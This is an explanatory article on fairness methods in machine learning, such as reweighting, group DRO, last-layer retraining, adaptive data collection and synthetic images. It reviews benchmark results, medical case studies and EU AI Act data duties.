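*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) compared models trained on collections of 1, 10 and 100 billion image-text pairs. Each model saw 100 billion examples in total, so the smaller collections were repeated. The test used photographs from households at different income levels. For the largest model, moving from 1 to 100 billion pairs raised accuracy from 32.3% to 34.1% for the poorest households and from 64.5% to 66.1% for the richest. The gap between them stayed at about 32 points.

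More web data made an earlier model more likely to label Black women's faces "criminal". *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) compared two models that chose a label for photographs of faces from a list that included "human being" and "criminal". The model trained on 400 million images chose "criminal" for 21.2% of Black women's faces, and the one trained on 2 billion chose it for 41.3%. Such associations partly reflect what appears together in the training data. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labelled the people in the 400-million-image collection and could predict 60% to 70% of the gender bias in two models from how often words and people of each gender occurred together.

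The quality of the added data seems to matter at this scale too. Sarridis and Kompatsiaris (2026) compared 194 public image-text models in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*. Worst-group accuracy tracked the size and quality of the training data more consistently than it tracked model size, and curated datasets gave improvements of up to 25% over uncurated ones of similar size. The models came from many developers, so other differences in training may account for some of the improvement.

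## Training methods that favour the worst-served group

A developer who cannot collect more data for a scarce group can still change how training uses the existing data. The simplest methods make the group's examples count for more. Others change the objective that training minimises, retrain one part of a trained model, or delete the examples that cause errors for the group.

### Making a group's examples count for more

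Oversampling repeats a scarce group's examples until the group reaches a chosen share of the training set. Some versions, such as SMOTE, add synthetic records instead of copies. Undersampling reaches the chosen share by discarding examples from the larger groups. Reweighting uses every example once but multiplies its error by a weight. To make the training average match the population the model will serve, each example's weight is

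weight = population share ÷ training share = γ ÷ α

*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) gives the general form of importance weighting, in which each example's weight is its probability in the target population divided by its probability in the training data.

Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population but supplies only 100 of 10,000 training examples. Each of its examples gets a weight of 0.10 ÷ 0.01 = 10, and each of the other 9,900 gets 0.90 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.91. The weighted average now represents the population but, as Rolf and colleagues showed, with more random variation than a well-chosen mix would give. Statisticians measure this cost with the effective sample size:

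effective size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights) = 10,000² ÷ (100 × 10² + 9,900 × 0.91²) ≈ 5,500

If individual errors have the same variance in both groups, the weighted average is about as uncertain as an ordinary average over 5,500 examples. Giving the two groups equal influence requires weights of 50 and about 0.5, which reduces this effective sample size much further, to about 400. Undersampling to 100 examples per group would leave 200 in total.

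### Group DRO

Weights that depend only on a group's size ignore how hard the group is to predict. Group DRO sets the weights during training, according to the model's current errors. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, train a model in these steps:

1. Give every group the same weight.
2. Take a training example and compute the model's loss on it, a number that grows with the size of the error.
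3. Multiply the weight of that example's group by e^(η × loss), where η is a small constant, then rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on the example, in proportion to its group's weight.
5. Repeat with the next example.

For example, if two groups start with weights of 0.5 each and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2, one update for each group with η = 0.1 moves the weights to about 0.475 and 0.525. Weight keeps shifting towards the group with the higher loss until the model improves on it.

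If the loss is a convex function of the model's parameters, so that any local minimum is also a global one, training with some fixed set of group weights would produce the same model as group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues show that with non-convex losses, including those of neural networks, there may be no fixed weights that work as well for the worst-served group as group DRO does.

### A comparison on four benchmarks

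Most tests of these methods use public datasets in which a shortcut predicts the answer for most examples. The task in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, is to predict whether a person has blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. The task in Waterbirds is to tell land birds from water birds, and most of the birds appear against the matching background. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it, or does neither, and words such as "never" usually accompany a contradiction. The task in CivilComments is to detect toxic online comments.

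In these benchmarks, a group is a combination of a label and a trait, such as blond men. Men as a whole supply 42% of the CelebA training images, so the benchmark mainly tests whether a model relies on sex as a clue to hair colour. It is less useful for studying groups of people who are scarce in the data overall.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tried 50 random combinations of training settings for each method on each benchmark. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

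| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-error training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Reweighting by answer | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Undersampling by answer | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Reweighting by group | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Undersampling by group | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
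| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three benchmarks, undersampling by group averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. Undersampling was also about eight times as fast per pass through the data. But on MultiNLI, making all six groups as small as the smallest leaves about 9,100 of 206,175 sentence pairs. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that this discards too much data, because the misleading words appear in only a small part of the dataset.

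Average-error training reached 79.7% worst-group accuracy on CelebA here but only 47.8% in a similar comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, who also chose their settings by that measure but tried fewer of them. The apparent benefit of a remedy therefore depends heavily on how thoroughly the researchers tuned the standard method.

### Why large models can undo reweighting

Weighting some examples more heavily affects training only while the model still makes errors on them. A large neural network can fit every training example, and the weights then have no effect because they multiply errors of zero.

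Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the class weights changed how often the networks answered "dog", but most of this effect had disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. On a typical test image, 82% of the models trained with different class weights agreed, about the same as the 78% among models that differed only in their random starting point. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a smaller replication, reached the same conclusion.

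Theory suggests why giving some examples more weight may not change the final classifier in simple cases. If a straight line can separate two classes perfectly, a linear classifier trained for a long time approaches the line farthest from the nearest examples on each side. That line depends on where the examples are, so counting some of them ten times does not move it.

A model could fit the training data perfectly without harming a small group, by learning the right rule and memorising only the exceptions. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) examines why large models tend not to do this. On CelebA, with reweighting, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. Networks large enough to fit the training data perfectly had a worst-group error above 60%, although their average error was lower.

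One explanation is that training favours the solution that requires the least memorising. If the shortcut works for 90% of the examples and is easier to detect than the real signal, a model can follow the shortcut and memorise the remaining 10%, which might take less memorising than following a noisy real signal. In simulations, the harm disappeared when half of the examples contradicted the shortcut or when the shortcut was much less informative than the real signal.

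One remedy is regularisation, which stops the model from fitting the training data perfectly, for example by penalising large parameter values (an L2 penalty) or stopping training early. With standard settings, group DRO and average-error training both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on CelebA. A strong L2 penalty raised group DRO's figure to 86.7%, and early stopping raised it to 88.3%. The same changes lowered the figure for average-error training to 37.8% and 25.0% respectively, because a model that cannot fit every example will get the rare ones wrong unless the training objective accounts for them.

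The right amount of regularisation is hard to predict. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty restored some of the effect of importance weighting, while dropout did not. An L2 penalty did not help group DRO on MultiNLI, but early stopping did.

Undersampling avoids much of the difficulty because it removes the examples that made the shortcut useful. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only models with weak regularisation, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for reweighting by group and 10.3 for group DRO, but by 1.5 for undersampling by group. In their 2020 study, Sagawa and colleagues found that a large model trained on an undersampled set of less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small model trained on all of it. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) includes a proof that discarding data until groups are equal in size lowers worst-group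 error for a linear classifier when the data contain enough extreme values.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network that performs poorly on a group may still have learned the features it needs to classify that group correctly. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on Waterbirds that had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. This rose to 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, so the network could recognise the birds but relied too heavily on the background.

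They correct this without retraining the whole network:

1. Train the network on all the data in the standard way.
2. Discard its final layer.
3. Take a small labelled set that the network has not trained on, and draw the same number of examples from every group.
4. Train a new final layer on these examples and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

They repeat the last two steps ten times with different random draws and average the resulting layers. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI and from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments. Reusing training examples in the third step worked less well, probably because the network already fits them and makes few errors on them.

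A new final layer can use only the features that the network has already learned, which may be why the mix of skin-lesion sources affected the models of Alloula and colleagues much less when only that layer was trained. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found on medical data that retraining the final layer can help the worst-served group but leaves models susceptible to shortcuts.

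### Removing the examples that cause errors

Undersampling discards majority examples at random, although some do much more harm than others. Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, look for the harmful ones:

1. For each training example, estimate how much its presence raises or lowers the model's confidence in the right answer on each example in a separate validation set.
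2. Average these effects within each group of the validation set.
3. Combine the group averages into one score for each training example, with more weight on groups where the model has a high loss.
4. Remove the training examples with negative scores and train again.

Measuring each training example's effect directly would mean retraining the model without each example in turn. D3M instead estimates the effect from how strongly each example influences the model's parameters, and averages the estimates over 100 models, each trained on half of the data.

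In one test, a model had to tell young faces from old ones in 50,000 celebrity photographs, of which 40,000 showed young women or old men. Jain and colleagues' method, D3M, removed about 10,000 photographs and raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 75.6%. Undersampling by group, which discards 30,000 photographs at random to equalise the groups, reached 68.5%. Reweighting by group matched D3M's 75.6%, but D3M needs group labels only for the validation set.

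Many of the photographs with the worst scores had wrong labels. For example, some people labelled "young" were marked as having grey hair when it looked platinum blond. Some of the improvement may therefore come from cleaning the data, which is useful but different from changing the mix of groups.

### How the choice of groups changes the result

All these methods require a developer to choose which groups matter, and the obvious choice can be wrong. Alloula et al. built four tasks modelled on a case in which chest drains had misled X-ray classifiers. In each task, a shortcut worked more often for one half of the data than for the other. In the X-ray task, the shortcut was a pacemaker and the halves were the two sexes. The presence or absence of a pacemaker matched the diagnosis in 95% of training images for one sex and 80% for the other, but was unrelated to the diagnosis in the test images.

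A developer who saw only the gap between the sexes would probably balance by sex. The table shows the results of different choices of group, averaged over the four tasks and two methods, group DRO and resampling. The last two columns compare the two halves of the data, which in the X-ray task are the two sexes.

| Groups that the method balanced | Accuracy for the worse-served half | Gap between the halves |
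|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| The two halves | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| Shortcut and answer | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Shortcut, answer and half | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Balancing the two halves of the data did not help, and the small losses are within the variation between runs. Balancing by the shortcut and the answer together halved the gap, although it ignored the trait that defined the gap. Counting every image of a man double, for example, does not change the proportion of men in whom a pacemaker matches the diagnosis. The link between shortcut and diagnosis can be broken only by giving different weights to images with and without the shortcut among patients with the same diagnosis.

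Alloula et al. found that overall performance correlated strongly (0.73 to 0.97) with how close each choice of groups could bring the training mix to the test mix. They could calculate this closeness because they had built the shortcut themselves. Developers with real data rarely know the cause so exactly, and Alloula et al. advise investigating it before balancing anything. Splitting a useful set of groups more finely made no significant difference, so it is safer to choose groups that are too narrow than to leave out the trait that matters.

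#### Oversampling in a dementia study

Results on real records also depend on how the groups are chosen. In *Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models*, Liu, Garg and colleagues (2026) used health records from the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota to predict who would develop dementia within a year. They identified poorer patients by three separate measures: a national ranking of neighbourhoods, a state ranking of neighbourhoods, and an index of each patient's own housing. They then used a version of SMOTE to balance poorer and richer patients in the training data.

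The table gives results for a random forest, with data from 3,041 people. It shows how much higher the error rate was for poorer patients, as a percentage of the rate for richer ones. A negative number means the model did better for poorer patients. The error rate is the average of the missed-case and false-alarm rates.

| Measure that defines the gap | No balancing | Balanced by national ranking | Balanced by state ranking | Balanced by housing |
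|---|---|---|---|---|
| National ranking | +8.4% | −5.8% | −30.4% | +25.1% |
| State ranking | +30.3% | +2.5% | +3.9% | +15.9% |
| Housing | +8.1% | +4.3% | −2.0% | +2.2% |

Balancing by one measure of poverty narrowed the gap on that measure but could widen or reverse the gap on another. Which patients count as poor depends on the measure. Of the patients who were poor by the housing index, only 12% were also poor by the national ranking, and 40% by the state ranking.

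The largest changes are also the least certain. Only 129 people counted as poorer under the national ranking, and 35 of them developed dementia, so the 30% test sample would contain about ten cases. One more missed case would raise the group's error rate by about five percentage points, enough on its own to move the gap from 8% to 25%. The evidence from a second cohort of 19,572 people is firmer. In that cohort, balancing by the state ranking narrowed the random forest's gap on that ranking from 6.4% to 1.6%, but widened logistic regression's gap on the national ranking from 5.6% to 9.3%. Liu and colleagues did not test any of the reductions for statistical significance.

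### When group labels are missing

Developers often do not know which group each training example belongs to. Labelling only a small validation set gives much of the benefit of labelling all the data, because group labels matter most when a developer chooses between trained models. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 percentage points, depending on the method. D3M and last-layer retraining also need group labels only on a small set.

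Some methods try to identify which examples belong to the badly served groups. Just Train Twice trains a model briefly, then trains a second model on a dataset that repeats many times the examples the first one got wrong. The reasoning is that a briefly trained model relies on shortcuts, so its mistakes show where the shortcuts fail. In Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, the method averaged 74.1%, below the 76.2% from reweighting examples by class, and it still needed a labelled validation set to choose its settings.

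Another approach is to infer the groups. Jain and colleagues group together validation examples whose predictions depend on different training examples from the rest, and then apply D3M. Without group labels, this raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 76.0% in the age task and from 57.9% to 81.0% on Waterbirds. On MultiNLI, however, they chose the pattern that defined the groups by inspection, so the method still relied on some human knowledge of the problem. Zewe, in *Researchers reduce bias in AI models while preserving or improving accuracy*, reports that finding an unknown bias this way takes some intuition about which groups to look for.

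No method can guarantee good accuracy for every possible group, because the examples a model gets wrong form a group with an accuracy of zero. Hashimoto and colleagues developed a method that protects any group above a minimum size without using group labels, for models that developers retrain on data from the users who keep using them.

### Closing a gap by making one group worse

A gap between two groups also shrinks if the model gets worse for the better-served one. This is usually called levelling down. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time for men and 80% for women. One remedy changes these figures to 88% and 82%, and another to 95% and 86%. The first leaves a gap of 6 points and the second a gap of 9, but the second is more accurate for both groups.

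Whether levelling down can be justified depends on what the model is used for. When people compete for the same jobs or loans, a more accurate model for one group can put members of the other at a disadvantage, so equal accuracy has some value in itself. Patients don't compete for a correct diagnosis, so women gain nothing when a model misses more sick men.

Worst-group accuracy is a better target than the gap, because making the best-served group worse cannot raise it. But it ignores what everyone else loses. Sagawa and colleagues report both figures for their group DRO experiments:

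| Benchmark | Accuracy | Average-error training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Average | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | Average | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | Worst group | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | Average | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |
| MultiNLI | Worst group | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On MultiNLI, reweighting lowered both average accuracy and accuracy for the worst-served group. On CelebA, group DRO lowered average accuracy by two points and raised accuracy for the worst-served group, blond men, by 41 points. Blond men appear in only about 85 of every 10,000 training images. In a test set of 10,000 images with the same mix, the model would get roughly 35 to 45 more of their images right and make about 240 more mistakes on the others.

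Some of that loss occurs because the model stops relying on a shortcut. Using the shortcut raises average accuracy on a test set that shares it with the training data, but not where the shortcut fails. In the experiments by Alloula et al., the standard model's AUC fell by 0.10 to 0.25 on a test set where the shortcut no longer predicted the answer, and balancing the right groups raised overall performance on that test set. A loss of accuracy for the majority is more worrying when it persists on data without the shortcut.

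To check for levelling down, a developer can report each group's accuracy before and after the remedy, with uncertainty ranges. Both models should be tested on the same examples, and the standard model used for comparison should be tuned as carefully as the remedied one. Each group's AUC helps to distinguish a real loss of information from a shift in the threshold. If another available model is better for every group, the developer should prefer it, regardless of the size of its accuracy gap.

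In the dementia study, a support vector machine's error rate was 3.6% higher for poorer patients than for richer ones, and a random forest's was 8.1% higher. These figures are from before any balancing, with patients grouped by housing. The support vector machine looks fairer by that measure, but its error rates were 0.47 for poorer patients and 0.46 for richer ones, close to the 0.50 of random guessing. The random forest had lower error rates for both groups, at 0.32 and 0.29.

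## Collecting or generating more data for a group

Reweighting, group DRO and last-layer retraining all reuse examples that a developer already has. A developer with money left can collect more data, but has to decide which groups to collect it from. In the pilot-sample method of Rolf and colleagues, the developer decides once, before the main collection starts. The developer can instead decide repeatedly, using the errors of the model trained so far.

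### Sampling the worst-served group first

Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, describe the basic loop:

1. Train an initial model on whatever data exist.
2. Measure its loss for each group on a separate set of labelled examples.
3. Collect a new labelled example, or a batch, from the group with the highest loss.
4. Update the model with the new data and return to step 2.

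Unlike group DRO, which reweights a fixed dataset, the loop brings in new examples, which reduce the group's variance as well.

Abernethy and colleagues prove a guarantee for losses that are convex in the model's parameters. If the loop runs for T steps with one new example each, and the final model averages the models from all the steps, then

expected worst-group loss ≤ lowest achievable worst-group loss + W × L/√T + 2R

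W is how far the parameters can move from their starting point, L is how steeply the loss can change, and R is the largest likely error in the measurements of step 2. Running four times as many steps halves the middle term. R depends on the group with the fewest measurement examples, so a scarce group needs new data for measuring the model as well as training it. *Fair Active Learning in Low-Data Regimes* (2023) makes the same point about estimating fairness, and its method splits the examples meant for estimating it equally between the groups.

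In a test on 101,766 hospital records, a logistic regression trained with the loop made fewer errors for the two oldest age groups than one trained to minimize average error. A small neural network also improved for its worst-served group, although the guarantee does not cover neural networks.

#### How much the loop can save

Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023) prove in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* that adaptive sampling needs about (d + k)/ε² examples to bring the worst-group error within ε of the best possible, where k is the number of groups and d measures how flexible the type of model is. The best known methods that fix the number of examples per group in advance need about dk/ε², according to Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025) in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*. With d = 100, k = 10 and ε = 0.05, adaptive sampling needs 44,000 examples and the fixed methods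 need 400,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Adaptive sampling needs fewer examples because nobody knows at the start which group is hard to learn. A plan fixed in advance has to give every group as many examples as the hardest one needs. An adaptive plan can start with a few examples from each group, stop sampling the groups on which the model is already accurate, and collect the rest from the others.

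Collecting one example at a time is impractical if each example requires recruiting a patient. Haghtalab and colleagues show that collecting data in a few rounds achieves much of the same reduction in the number of examples needed, provided some model of the chosen type would predict correctly for everyone. Under that condition, with k groups, three rounds reduce the main term in that number from about dk/ε to d√k/ε, which is about a threefold reduction for ten groups.

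Noisy labels take away much of the benefit of learning groups together. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, study groups that share the same best rule but whose labels are wrong at a constant rate, such as 25%. They prove that the number of examples needed then includes a term of about k/ε², where k is the number of groups and ε is the allowed excess error, unless learning each group separately takes fewer examples. This term comes from having to check the rule's accuracy on each group. By the standard formula, telling an error rate of 27% from one of 25% takes about 3,700 labelled examples, and examples from one group do not help to check another.

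### When the loop wastes money

The loop collects more data for a group with high error, but this does not help when the error comes from noise. Shekhar, Fields and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification*, ran a version of it on census data, predicting income for four groups defined by sex and race. White men had the lowest accuracy although they made up 63% of the data. A logistic regression reaches only about 80.5% accuracy for white men even when it has to fit no other group, so the loop kept collecting records that could not raise their accuracy. Chen and colleagues had found much more noise in men's incomes than in women's in similar data.

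The result was different for a task with face photographs. Accuracy was lowest for Asian people, who appeared in 14% of the photographs, and adaptive sampling gave higher worst-group accuracy than equal sampling or the dataset's natural mix.

Shekhar and colleagues propose a modified loop that compares each accuracy measurement for a group with all the earlier ones and gives priority to groups whose accuracy is still rising. On artificial data in which one group's accuracy could not improve further, this left worst-group accuracy about the same and raised the other group's accuracy by four points. Abernethy and colleagues suggest the simpler safeguard of drawing a fixed proportion of the new examples from the whole population.

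A loop that always follows the latest measurements may also stop sampling a group that needs more data, if the model happens to do well on that group's first few examples. In simulations by Shekhar and colleagues, a loop of this kind often ended up with the wrong mix of groups. Their algorithm adds a margin for uncertainty to each group's measured loss and guarantees every group a minimum number of examples.

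#### Price and rate of learning

Sampling the worst-served group first also ignores how much an example costs and how much the model learns from it. *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets* (Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a hypothetical model that detects deforestation in four countries. The budget is 1,000, and an image costs 2 in country 3 and 1 elsewhere. A country's score is the square root of its effective number of images. Each of its own images counts as 1, or 0.5 in country 2, and each image from another country counts as 0.3.

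| Strategy | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 | Country 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of images from each | 19.5 | 16.7 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 18.8 |
| Worst-served country first | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Highest average score | 25.5 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 25.5 | 21.4 |

To equalise the scores, the worst-first rule must collect about 467 images from country 2, where each image teaches least, and 133 from each of the others. The plan with the highest average collects 500 images each from countries 1 and 4 and none from the other two. Under this plan, countries 2 and 3 each score about 1.5 points lower, and countries 1 and 4 each score about 6.7 points higher. Which plan is better depends on how much each country's score matters, so Cai and colleagues let the developer set a weight for each group.

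Developers often cannot buy data from a group directly, only from sources that contain the group in different proportions. *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources* (Harding, Singh and Kandasamy, 2026) gives the example of estimating the average body mass index in a state where 25% of adults are physically active. An urban clinic charges $1 per person, and 80% of its patients are active. A rural clinic charges $2, and its patients match the state's population. The last column of the table shows the effective sample size, which reflects the precision lost to reweighting, for a budget of $1,000.

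| Plan | People measured | Active | Inactive | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban clinic only | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 346 |
| Rural clinic only | 500 | 125 | 375 | 500 |
| 152 urban, 424 rural | 576 | 228 | 348 | 529 |

The best plan over-represents active people, because urban patients are cheap to recruit and add more information than the mismatch with the population removes. The developer then has to average each group separately and weight the averages by population share. If the developer instead wants equally good estimates for active and inactive people, the best plan under the same formula changes to about 600 urban and 200 rural patients.

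Harding and colleagues assume that an active person at one clinic resembles an active person at the other. The intensive-care experiments suggest that this assumption often fails between hospitals, so a real plan would need a way to test whether data from the sources agree.

### Collecting more data or changing the label

Before buying data, a developer can try to find out whether a gap comes from too few examples or from a bad label. AEquity, a method by Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, does this with a small sample:

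1. Take an equal number of examples from each group, such as 512 chest X-rays from Black patients and 512 from White patients.
2. Pass them through an existing network and train an autoencoder, a model that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the network's internal representations.
3. Plot the reconstruction error against the number of examples, and use the curve's shape to estimate how many examples the group needs. A higher value means a group that is harder to learn.
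4. Compare the groups' values with each other and with the value for both groups together.

If two groups have very different values among people with the same label, the label may mean different things for them, and the developer should look for another label. Under the method, the developer collects a balanced sample if pooling the groups does not make learning harder, and collects from the group with the higher value if it does.

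Gulamali and colleagues tested the advice about labels on a known case in which an algorithm used health-care costs as a proxy for health-care needs. Among patients labelled high-risk by total cost, the values for Black and White patients differed by 0.47. When the label was the number of active chronic conditions instead, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The method needed only 1,024 patients to detect this.

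The X-ray experiment used a ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on 30,000 images chosen on the method's advice. The gap in AUC between Black and White patients shrank by between 29% and 96.5% across nine findings, five of which are shown in the table.

| Finding | White patients, before | White patients, after | Black patients, before | Black patients, after | Reduction in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
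| Partial lung collapse (atelectasis) | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 90.6% |
| Collapsed lung (pneumothorax) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 49.4% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 96.5% |
| Pneumonia | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 59.5% |
| Consolidation | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 29.0% |

The percentage reductions overstate how well the method worked. The largest, 96.5%, was for a gap that was only about 0.01 to begin with. The gap for pneumonia narrowed because the model got worse for White patients, and for consolidation the model got worse for both groups. The clearest success was for partial lung collapse, where performance rose by 0.05 for Black patients and did not fall for White patients.

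The gains were much smaller with a vision transformer, a larger and more accurate network. For four of the nine findings, the method kept the dataset's natural mix. AUC for Black patients rose by more than 0.01 for only one finding, pneumonia. Switching from the ResNet to the transformer raised their AUC far more than changing the data did. With ordinary data collection, the switch raised it by 0.06 to 0.28, depending on the finding, but still left gaps of 0.07 for collapsed lung and 0.05 for consolidation.

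The rule for choosing a group is also less clear in practice than in its published form. In a third test, on predicting deaths from a national health survey, the values were 7.0 for White people, 6.6 for Black people and 7.0 for both together. The published rule favours collecting data from White people, who had the higher value, but Gulamali and colleagues prioritised Black people. This narrowed the gap, so the choice may have been right, but it did not follow from the rule.

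In *Can Improved Data Representation Support AI for Health Equity?*, Vethman, Bouwman and Veenman (2025) vary each group's share of the training data while holding the total amount of data and the disease rate fixed. They then vary the amount of data from each group separately, which shows whether one group's data improve, reduce or don't affect the model's performance on another group.

One study used health records from 167,729 people in the northern Netherlands to predict who would develop heart disease. The AUC for people over 50 rose until they made up about half of the training data, then levelled off. Changing the mix of training data did not affect the gaps between men and women or between people with and without higher education, so recruiting for balance on those traits would probably not close them. There were too few non-Western migrants to test whether their share of the training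 data mattered. They made up 1.3% of the cohort, compared with nearly 15% of the Dutch population.

### Diverse images in dermatology

More varied data has helped skin-lesion classifiers. In *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022), Daneshjou and colleagues tested existing models on 656 photographs covering a range of skin tones, with diagnoses confirmed by laboratory examination of the tissue. The models did worse on darker skin and on uncommon diseases. Fine-tuning them on the diverse photographs narrowed the performance gap between light and dark skin.

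Dermatologists who looked at the same photographs also did worse on dark skin. Dermatologists' visual judgements often supply the training labels, so existing collections may have both fewer images of dark skin and more wrong labels for those images. The new photographs improved both the number of dark-skin images and the accuracy of their labels, so the experiment cannot show which improvement mattered more.

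*Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reviews research up to September 2026 and reports that studies still rarely give error rates by skin tone. In PROVE-AI, a study that tested a melanoma algorithm on patients as they came to the clinic, 96% of the 435 participants were White. Pham and colleagues also caution that demographic balance alone does not remove bias, because the types of lesion, the disease rate and the way doctors confirm a diagnosis matter too.

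### Synthetic examples

When real patients are hard to find, a developer can generate images instead. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*. They trained a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic images, on medical images, many of them unlabeled. They then used it to generate images of particular diagnoses in particular groups, and added these to the real training set.

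The added synthetic images helped most on data from sources absent from the training set. For chest X-rays, accuracy rose by 5.2% and the gap between groups shrank by 44.6%. For skin conditions, sensitivity to high-risk cases rose by 63.5% and the gap shrank by a factor of 7.5. These are relative changes, so sensitivity must have started at no more than about 61%, and the classifier without synthetic images missed at least about 39% of the high-risk cases in that test.

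Synthetic data adds little information about a group if the generator was trained on few real cases from it. Suppose a developer estimates a group's average from ten people whose values have a variance of 1. The expected squared error is 1/10. If the developer then generates 10,000 synthetic people around that estimate, their average has almost exactly the same expected squared error, because the synthetic data repeats the error in the original estimate. Training on all 10,000 would make a model more confident in that error.

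The gains must therefore come from elsewhere, such as unlabelled images or other groups. A generator may learn how a disease looks from images of light skin and how dark skin looks from images of healthy patients, then combine the two. The result is useful if the disease looks the same on both apart from the background colour. Pham and colleagues report that there is too little research on darker skin to tell which apparent differences come from pigmentation and which from the choice of lesions or the way the pictures were taken. Developers still need real patients from the group to test the model, because a synthetic test set would repeat the generator's errors. Training each new generator on the previous one's output creates further problems.

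### Consent, privacy and legal duties

Collecting more data from a group puts the burden on its members, who may have reasons to refuse. Gulamali and colleagues mention the long history of mistrust between minority patients and medicine, but argue that measuring bias openly can help rebuild trust. Pressure to fill a quota can also lead collectors to skip proper procedures. In October 2019, the New York Daily News reported on contractors gathering face scans for Google, which wanted more people with darker skin in its data. According to the newspaper, they had offered homeless people in Atlanta $5 gift cards and had not always told them that a phone was recording their faces.

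Privacy risks are greater for small groups, since a record with a rare combination of traits is easier to trace to one person. Better data can also serve purposes that the group would oppose. For example, more accurate face search can make its members easier to track. Vethman and colleagues note concerns about surveillance and power, and the risk that people will debate who is in the data instead of whether anyone should build the system.

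Every method of targeted collection also requires recording who belongs to which group. European privacy law restricts sensitive data such as ethnicity and health. Some traits, like physical activity in the clinic example, are unknown until the developer has paid to measure them.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets legal requirements for the data used to develop high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also have statistical properties suited to the people on whom the system will be used, and reflect the setting in which it will be used. Developers must look for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, and take steps to correct them.

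The article as adopted let developers process sensitive data to find and correct bias, but only where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They had to restrict access to the data and delete them once they had corrected the bias. These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026. Amendments made in 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

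The law does not specify what share of the training data each group must make up, so a developer who claims that its data are "sufficiently representative" will need evidence of the model's accuracy for each group as well as the number of records from each.

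## Retraining when poorly served users leave

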